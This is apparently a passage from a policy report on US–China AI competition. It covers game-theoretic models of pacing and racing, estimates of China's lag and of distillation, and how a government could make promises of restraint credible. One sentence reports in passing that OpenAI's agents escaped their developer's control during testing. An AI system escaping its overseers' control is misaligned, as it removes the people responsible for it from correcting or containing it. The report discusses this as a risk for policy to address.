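The last column follows from the paper's two cutoffs. The lower one is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.05 here. Below it, neither firm keeps pacing, because a firm that races forever gets more than joint pacing would give it, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.15. Above it, joint racing breaks down, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace but can get stuck racing, as in a stag hunt.

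In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint also requires patience, because a cheater gains for at least one period before being punished. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see and respond to each other's progress immediately. The threat of permanent racing can then sustain joint pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing, as long as the hazard is not above the upper cutoff.

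### What happens to a firm that slows down alone?

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses other values and a hazard between the cutoffs, the leader starts on the safety threshold with a small lead. It paces until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader receives 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Its slowdown produced only a short period of safety, and it lost its lead. If the rival had also paced after catching up, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety. Whether slowing down first is a mistake therefore depends on how the rival will respond, which the leader cannot yet observe.

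The two figures differ by only about 1.5 percent. A profit-maximising firm would still race, but a government might not, since it would presumably count deaths and destruction as well as lost income. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms count any of the wider social losses.

Only the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is more capable. A follower that paused alone would lose ground without reducing the risk. The pacing strategy therefore requires the leader to pause while the follower catches up, and permanent joint pacing begins only when they are level. These terms would be harder for Washington to accept than for Beijing.

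Starting late makes a pause less attractive because the firms remain exposed to disaster while they wait and their profits stop growing. With the illustrative values and a hazard of 0.10, two firms that are level would pause only if safety research needed less than about 3.2 years to catch up with them. Otherwise, both would prefer to keep racing and accept the risk.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the first falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the second from 0.15 to 0.06, because pacing then sacrifices less growth and a smaller danger is enough to justify it. A government that doubts its rival's promises could therefore still make restraint more likely by funding safety research, preferably research that both sides can use.

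### Why can transparency help in one model and hurt in another?

AI companies often use a finished model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival believes it is still pacing. By the time the rival responds, the firm that raced has a lead it can keep.

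With the illustrative values and a hazard of 0.10, joint pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than about 5.8 years. At a hazard of 0.06, the limit falls to about one year. Below 0.05, joint pacing cannot last however short the delay is, and above 0.15 it can last with any delay. These numbers depend entirely on the chosen values, but it is plausible that when the danger is moderate, restraint depends heavily on each side seeing what the other is building. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

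This result is compatible with the earlier finding that ignorance is safest, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose their precautions once. The information cannot deter anyone from cutting precautions, because nobody can respond later. If it shows that the race is close, it gives both teams a reason to cut them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm learns whether its rival has sped up, and it can speed up in response. A firm that expects its rival to notice therefore has less reason to speed up first.

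An inspector who confirms that an American company has not exceeded an agreed limit will probably also learn how far ahead the company is, and Beijing might learn it too. Transparency is therefore most useful when the two sides already have an agreement to enforce and enough time to respond to a breach. It is most dangerous when they are close in the race, have agreed on nothing and expect the race to end soon. An inspection that reported only whether a company had kept to the limit, and not its scores, might avoid some of that danger.

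### Can a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

In both the RAND model and the pacing model, a large enough danger makes restraint worthwhile. By contrast, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy.

In a simplified version of the argument, AGI fails with the same probability whoever deploys it, and failure ruins both sides equally. If a country waits, its rival deploys, and the country is ruined if the system fails and gains nothing if it works. If the country deploys first, it is still ruined if the system fails, but it wins the prize if the system works. The risk of ruin is the same either way, so deploying first is better even if ruin would mean extinction. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both countries rush to deploy although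 each expects to lose by it. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it makes deployment a losing bet under more conditions without giving either country a reason to wait.

Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the benefit of a safe win, which they set at 1. If the two countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of their settings, their formulas imply that a country does better to match a rival's pause once C reaches about 1.6. It does better to pause alone only if C is at least about 8.9. Between those values, each country would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

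When one country has a lead, the two differ in when they would pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both chose the same strategy. It would then pause alone once C reached about 1.4, but the follower would join only at about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader therefore has more room to hold back, but the follower is also more tempted to exploit its rival's restraint.

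The case for pausing alone relies on an unusual idea of a pause, in which a country that pauses can still win the race. Its chance of winning is 18 percent when the two countries are level and 62 percent in the example with a lead. This is closer to very careful development than to a halt. A country that stopped completely would have no chance of winning, so pausing alone would look much worse. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither point affects the more modest result that two sufficiently worried countries would each want to pause if the other did.

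The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether a country's restraint can prevent the catastrophe. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that coming second is worth almost nothing. He accepts that RAND's more hopeful result could hold before a race begins, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate. Roussel and colleagues allow the rival to pause too, and they make the risk depend on how careful the winner is. Under those assumptions, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out.

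Tan's assumptions fit best when the two sides are almost level and both are about to deploy. If one side is well ahead, its restraint at least postpones the danger, which might leave enough time for safety research or negotiations. His assumption that the winner takes everything is also open to doubt. Chinese developers have continued to attract users and investors with models behind the American frontier, although he would reply that AGI will be different. Roussel and colleagues think rising fear makes a moratorium more likely, while Tan predicts that an accident short of extinction will deter nobody, because the winner would still take everything. This disagreement matters for policy because many advocates of a pause expect a frightening accident to change governments' minds.

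Tan proposes two remedies: making the developer of an unsafe system liable for twice the damage each side would suffer, and sharing the winner's gains. Liability could work within one country, but no court could impose it between Washington and Beijing. Sharing the gains is therefore the more relevant idea, though the winner would be tempted to break its promise to share.

### How do people and AI models play the race?

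Game theory assumes that players calculate correctly, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front won a prize of 100.

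Each unsafe choice also raised the risk that the winner would lose everything. The researchers set the maximum risk, for a player who had always chosen unsafely, at 10, 60 or 90 percent. People's caution did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 percent conditions, though the researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90. People's general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

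At the highest risk, two players who always chose unsafely could expect only about 7 each, far less than a careful pair. Careful pairs were still fragile, because a player could gain a lot from the first unsafe choice. In a nine-round race against a player who is always careful, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize instead of half and adds only a 10 percent risk of losing it, which raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

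Unplanned analyses found a strong link between unsafe choices and the rival's last move. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, those further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. In a simpler version, the effect was reversed. The researchers also warn that none of these links shows cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race.

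*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original, had AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. People's play was also much more varied. All eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified occurred among people, while GPT-5-nano's games fell almost entirely into three.

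It is unclear whether the models understood what they were doing. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in more detail, it correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. They describe their results as exploratory. A government that asks an AI model for advice on an arms race should know that the answer may depend on which company built the model.

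Both experiments provide only limited evidence about states. The human players were strangers who could not talk, negotiate or inspect each other's work, whereas a government has advisers and months to think. The loser also kept its earnings if the winner's gamble failed, while a failed superintelligence could ruin both countries. The experiments therefore did not test whether a shared danger makes people hold back, which is the main point on which Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues. They do give some support to the idea that restraint depends on the rival's last move, since people responded more to that than to the size of the risk.

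## How long could the United States slow down before China caught up?

In the models above, a competitor with a comfortable lead can usually be more cautious than one that is nearly level with its rival. By most estimates, American AI companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. But the United States could probably stop for longer than that before losing its lead, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American AI models and would slow down too without new ones to learn from. How much longer depends on how much Chinese companies learn from those models.

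### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

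Other measures suggest the two countries are almost level. On Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503 points. The best Chinese model, made by ByteDance, had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put this lead at 2.7 percent and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", as reported in MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers* (2026). Global Times cites the same figure to show how close the competition is.

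That percentage means very little, because Arena's chess-style rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would leave the models as far apart as before but cut the percentage gap to 1.6 percent. A 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons. That margin is small, but many questions people ask chatbots are too easy to show which model is more capable. Raymond Perrault, co-director of the AI Index, himself warned that the tools for evaluating models are struggling to keep up.

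The choice of test matters too. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which covered 447 models, found gaps of 1.4 to 6.8 percent depending on the method. It also found that companies' own figures overstated their models' scores by about five percentage points, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

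Timing explains some of the rest. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that companies release models every few weeks or months, so the measured gap jumps with each release even if the underlying research advances smoothly. Later in the year, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3's successor K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly hurt Chinese models.

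These tests cover only released models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. But China has unreleased models too. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec warns in *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) that the real gap could therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

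### How much of China's progress comes from American progress?

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who saves energy by "drafting," or riding close behind a leader who blocks the wind. Economists use the term diffusion for this kind of progress, which a follower makes because of the leader's work. Distillation is the channel of diffusion that gets the most attention.

Distillation is attractive because a company that trains on a finished model's answers can skip much of the reinforcement learning that produced it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American companies now get much of their progress this way. The method takes up more than half of their computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced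 by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Both models were DeepSeek's, so the experiment shows that distillation works but not how much Chinese companies gain from American models.

Chinese firms have tried to use it on a large scale. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) cited an Anthropic report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic campaigns against policies that would help China catch up, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on its models.

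The most useful estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. As ChinaTalk reports the estimate, leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capabilities have improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

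IFP's computing ratio implies that China would be 13 months behind without diffusion, meaning everything it gains from American work. Subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to diffusion leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch measured. ChinaTalk's two adjustments make the figures fit less well. If American companies have another two months' lead in unreleased models, the true gap would be about nine months, and diffusion would save China only four. But ChinaTalk also thinks diffusion saves China more than 6.5 months, because it includes stolen secrets, published research and training data that becomes much cheaper a few months after American companies first buy it. For both adjustments to be right, China would have to be more than 15 months behind without diffusion, which is more than the computing ratio implies.

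Other estimates do little to settle this. Saif Khan, a policy researcher, told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. His estimate agrees with IFP's result, but he has written for IFP on the same subject, so it is probably not independent evidence.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks the effect of distillation has been oversold, because outputs from frontier models help a new model start reasoning well but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Hindustan Times notes that more than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in the United States. Ideas can also spread without distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven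 months despite limited public information. American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. According to Global Times, Bloomberg reported that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen while training one of its own models.

American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences mainly hide a model's reasoning. But when a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can still see the code and the steps the model took, and ChinaTalk thinks this is where Chinese companies have learned most from American ones. If the defences last, the gap should widen over the next year even if American companies do nothing else.

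### Why might catching up take longer than the lead?

A lag of seven months means that American companies had China's present capabilities seven months ago. It does not mean that Chinese companies need seven months to reach America's present capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the difference. His follower makes progress in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. In its simplest form,

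follower's monthly progress = a + δ(F − F_B),

where a is its own research, F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is 100 points. Each month, the follower's own research closes 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap. The follower catches up in 12 months. At first it gains almost 17 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued, but the follower slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to copy. After six months, the gap is about 31 points and the follower gains fewer than 8 a month. In general, the catch-up time in months is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the number of points the follower's own research closes each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each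 month.

Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI systems that speed up research. A follower six months behind again takes 12 months to catch up, but only because Gan built both numbers into the model. He took them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had offered them as judgements. He then used the model to calculate how strong diffusion must be for both to hold. The result was that 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader, a share no one has measured directly.

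The more interesting result is what happens when the follower has the same six-month lag but relies less on diffusion.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader. It catches up in less than six months because computing power keeps growing, so it can now repeat the leader's last six months of research faster than the leader did.

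China seems closest to the second row. The follower in the first row does as much research of its own as a country with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, but IFP's ratio of 16 to one would give China about 6 percent. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so China would work a quarter as fast as the United States, close to the follower in the second row. On these assumptions, the United States could halt for about nine months instead of 12. If Beren is right about distillation, the figure could be nearer to six.

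A one-month lead can also mean a small or large gap in capability, depending on how fast AI is progressing. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but progress accelerates, so the second half takes only three months. When the leader finished, a rival six months behind would have made less than a third of that progress. A lead that allows a comfortable pause today could therefore be a decisive advantage in a few years.

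### A halt, a compute limit or a delayed release

The United States could slow down without stopping. IFP points out that "pacing" could refer to many different policies, which would affect the American lead in quite different ways.

A complete halt uses up the lead fastest. In Gan's main calibration, a leader that stops for 12 months and spends the time on safety research lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. (The high starting figure comes from another AI Futures Project judgement, that full-speed development would carry a 75 percent risk even without a foreign rival.) This assumes that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from the other, for example by stopping its programme. If both countries continue to the end, the halt lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent. The case for halting alone therefore depends heavily on whether the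 first country to finish could, and would, remove the danger from the other.

A leader that limits its computing power still makes progress. In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower never overtakes as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually passes it unless the leader finishes first. In the full calibration, a leader that normally spends half its computing power on making its AI more capable could cut that share to about 0.85 percent and still finish first, after 47 months. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the follower in Gan's model does very little research of its own. If the follower's research ran at a quarter of the leader's speed, the threshold under the same formula would be about 3 percent.

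ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion from IFP's figures. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so companies that give up a large share of their computing power lose a smaller share of their lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same number of months, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their 13-month lead. ChinaTalk expects such a limit to use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

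The third option is to keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months from copying American models, and American companies hold every new model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, so the gap between the best models on sale might hardly change, and the gap between the best models in existence could grow. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

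That is plausible for release delays, but they protect the lead only because they do not slow development. They would give companies more time to test a model before criminals could use it, but would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A longer delay would also make it harder for Beijing to see how far American companies had got, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy makes joint pacing difficult to sustain.

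The benefit to the public may not last long either. Most of the leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that people should expect any danger from today's best American AI to arrive from China about six months later. American companies could lose customers in the meantime. Axios noted in July that many businesses may already be better off with a nearly equal model that costs 40 percent less and that they can run on their own computers. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

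### Can a national safety rule make the world less safe?

In Gan's model, some safety rules reduce the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the danger to the world. One such rule requires the leader to slow down and move computing power into safety research whenever the monthly chance of catastrophe would exceed a ceiling. Another lets companies use only older models for AI research. Without a foreign rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the rule on older models raises it to 87 percent.

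This happens because both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then has time to nearly catch up, so the world has two highly dangerous AI programmes for months. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Spreading the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader spends 5 percent of its computing power on capability research and 25 percent on safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41 percent.

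This result is a problem for anyone who wants to wait until the danger is obvious before slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources away from the riskiest research, so the slowdown would come late. They also recommend extending the American lead beforehand. That would help, but in Gan's model halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9.

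The exact percentages deserve little weight, since Gan calls the calibration illustrative and chose many of the inputs himself. For example, he assumes that three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half of the capability range. The mechanism is more plausible than the numbers. A country that slows down near the end of that range, with a less careful rival close behind, may just give that rival time to catch up.

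### Would any lead be large enough?

In September, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Taken literally, this limit is too strict if diffusion matters, because the follower then needs longer than its lag to catch a leader that has stopped. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, kept hearing on a trip to Washington that the United States should extend its lead so that it could slow down safely. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, no one had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they supported that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

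Qian argues that no number would settle the matter because the fear of China doesn't really depend on measured capabilities. When tests show that China is behind, people point to another advantage, such as its engineers, electricity or data. She finds most of these unconvincing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She fears that if people replace each worry the evidence dispels with a new one, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

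People draw different conclusions from similar estimates, which supports her. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counts. ChinaTalk starts with almost the same gap but concludes that the United States has room to slow down.

A sufficient lead may exist even though nobody in Washington has named one, and its size depends on what the pause is for. If a government wanted six months of safety research and needed two more to notice a Chinese surge and restart its own programme, it would need a lead that took China a little more than eight months to close. Some of the military fear may also be exaggerated. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means little on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. That would not reassure someone who expects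 superintelligence to arrive suddenly, or who worries about cyberattacks, which need no new weapons or training. Qian's argument is strongest against people who want a larger lead but cannot say which of these dangers it would protect them from.

### What if China held back first?

China could also slow down first, though as the follower it would achieve less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, its pause would not reduce the danger at all. In Gan's model, the follower also poses some danger, but even if it stopped at the start and never resumed, the global chance of catastrophe would fall only from 80 percent to 75 percent, because the leader would still be racing.

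A temporary pause might set China back less than it appears to. In the simple version of Gan's model, a follower keeps pace six months behind the leader. If it stops for six months, it falls 12 months behind. But the wider gap gives it more to learn from when it restarts, and it would recover half of the lost ground in about five months. This works only if diffusion continues and the leader keeps a steady pace without gaining a decisive advantage in the meantime. American efforts to prevent distillation therefore have the side effect of making a pause more damaging to China, because it would find it harder to catch up afterwards.

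China has safer ways to go first. It could do more safety research without slowing its AI development. In the version of Gan's model in which both countries continue to the end, a 12-month American pause leaves a 94 percent risk if the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader normally does, but 62 percent if it learns just as fast. Beijing could also stop companies from publishing their most dangerous models for anyone to download. Chinese companies would lose some of their popularity abroad, much of which comes from free downloads. But fewer criminals would have access to powerful AI, which they could use to attack Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as American ones.

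American officials might not believe that China was holding back by choice. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has postponed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. If the Chinese government had ordered the same delay for safety reasons, American officials would have found it hard to tell the difference.

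## How can restraint be made believable to a rival?

If Washington announced that it was slowing AI development, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that planned to race in secret would make the same announcement. Political scientists have studied this problem since the early Cold War, and most of their answers rely on costly signals, including penalties a government would suffer for breaking its word.

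Thinking about credible commitments owes much to Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the United States took on security commitments around the world after 1945 and needed its enemies to believe that it would go to war over them. In the 1950s, Schelling suggested that a state could make such commitments more credible by tying its own hands. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has more reason to expect a fight. Schelling saw it as a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". To make a promise of restraint credible, a government has to do the reverse and make it harder for itself to race or attack.

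### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to send a costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the penalties that voters and other domestic groups impose on a leader who doesn't follow through. They can also sink costs by incurring them at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these signals differ in when the government bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on the government's later actions. These two distinctions allow four combinations, and Quek added the missing two, instalment costs and reducible costs.

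| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Money already spent on a centre for monitoring training runs |
| Instalment | Later | No | The yearly cost of running that centre |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge or a law |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit that it forfeits by exceeding a training limit |

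Quek's own examples concern threats. A state that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately and recovers some of the cost only if it fights, because the shelters reduce its wartime losses. Building them therefore makes its threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement shortly after Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals were preparing for casualties.

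Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost Country X 0, 2 or 10. A small cost helped only when it was reducible, raising the average rating from 3.11 to 4.04, and a large reducible cost raised it to 4.95. A small sunk cost made no significant difference, but a large one raised the rating from 3.42 to 4.27. Instalment costs had the weakest effect, and even a large one was not significantly more convincing than a free threat. These judgements were about threats by an imaginary country, so they are only indirect evidence about promises of restraint, but they suggest that a low-cost signal may be no more convincing than a free one.

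### When does a pledge stop working?

Suppose a government would lose votes and allies worth 10 points if it broke a public pledge. It will keep the pledge if breaking it would gain 5 points, but the pledge won't restrain it if the gain would be 50. A rival can make the same calculation and, however sincere the president sounds, will trust the pledge only in the first case.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) derive this condition for a case in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against every other country indefinitely. They stress that AI may never provide such an advantage. But a rival that expected the United States to gain one might attack first, so the United States would want to promise not to use its AI to threaten other countries' survival.

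Patell and Guest identify two reasons why the rival might not believe this promise. The first, the power-shift problem, is that the gain from breaking it grows as AI becomes more capable. A pledge with a penalty of 10 works while the gain from breaking it is 5 and fails once the gain reaches 50, even if the president's intentions have not changed. The second is that the penalty may weaken. Other countries cannot easily punish a state that no longer needs them, and a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited.

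The type-shift problem is that governments and their aims change. A president who places little value on dominating other countries may lose office to one who values it highly, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the example, the gain then rises from 5 to 50 without any change in the technology. A penalty of 60 for breaking a pledge would restrain both presidents, but it is hard to find a penalty that large which a government would accept and could not escape later.

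### Can a government buy trust with money?

Spending money up front is a poor way to make a promise of restraint believable, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being believed. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20. A restrained US government, which would gain nothing by dominating its rival, would pay up to 20 to avoid that war. An aggressive one that expected to gain 50 from dominance would pay up to 70, since being believed would both prevent the war and give it the chance to dominate. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs have the same problem, because the government pays them whatever it does later.

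Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could place money or other assets in escrow with an independent third party, which would keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike audience costs, this penalty would not depend on voters caring about a promise to a foreign rival. The deposit would still have to be worth at least as much as the gain from breaking the promise, and Washington could wait until it got the deposit back before breaking its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in another country indefinitely, while American companies use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach.

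An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time. Patell and Guest also speculate about depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They acknowledge that escrow is far outside normal security policy and that Washington seems very unlikely to accept it today.

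### Removing the option to break the promise

A government could also try to make its promise impossible to break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design decisive new weapons, or that they would refuse to use them even if their operator asked. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would not need to worry that the next president might break the promise.

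A rival would struggle to become certain, however. Developers cannot yet make models reliably refuse requests. The rival would also have to check every powerful system it knew about and rule out secret ones. A system with no dangerous capabilities of its own might still contribute to research that led to a weapon, or help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider making each generation pass the guarantee on to the next, but this could also make a badly chosen goal permanent.

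Weapons could be designed to fire only after an enemy attacks, but both sides would have an incentive to fool the sensors, the owner to unlock the weapons and the enemy to keep them locked. A rule that disables a missile when it enters a certain country's airspace is simpler, because it depends only on the missile's location. Even so, the rest of the arsenal would have to follow similar rules, or the rival would worry about those weapons instead.

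For the near term, Patell and Guest propose more conventional measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. The Defense Department could also stop using a waiver that lets it report certain secret programmes to only a few members of Congress. None of these measures would be enough alone, and new rules for secret AI weapons might persuade a rival that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think several measures together may be enough, depending on how worried the rival already is.

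### How much reassurance is enough?

A rival can decide against war without being certain that it won't be dominated later. Suppose it would lose 20 units of value by attacking now and 100 by being dominated later. It then has no reason to attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is 20 percent or less.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would use it. The overall chance is about 29 percent, so the rival attacks. If American measures reduce the last figure from 60 to 40 percent, the overall chance falls just below 20 percent and the rival waits. A rival already certain of the first two conditions would need much more reassurance, because the last figure would have to fall to 20 percent.

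Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion. They think a credible promise of restraint would take a great deal of policy work, and probably technical breakthroughs, if the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use that advantage. They consider such a promise much more feasible if the rival has realistic doubts about American capabilities and intentions. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

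### Is it easier to promise not to build?

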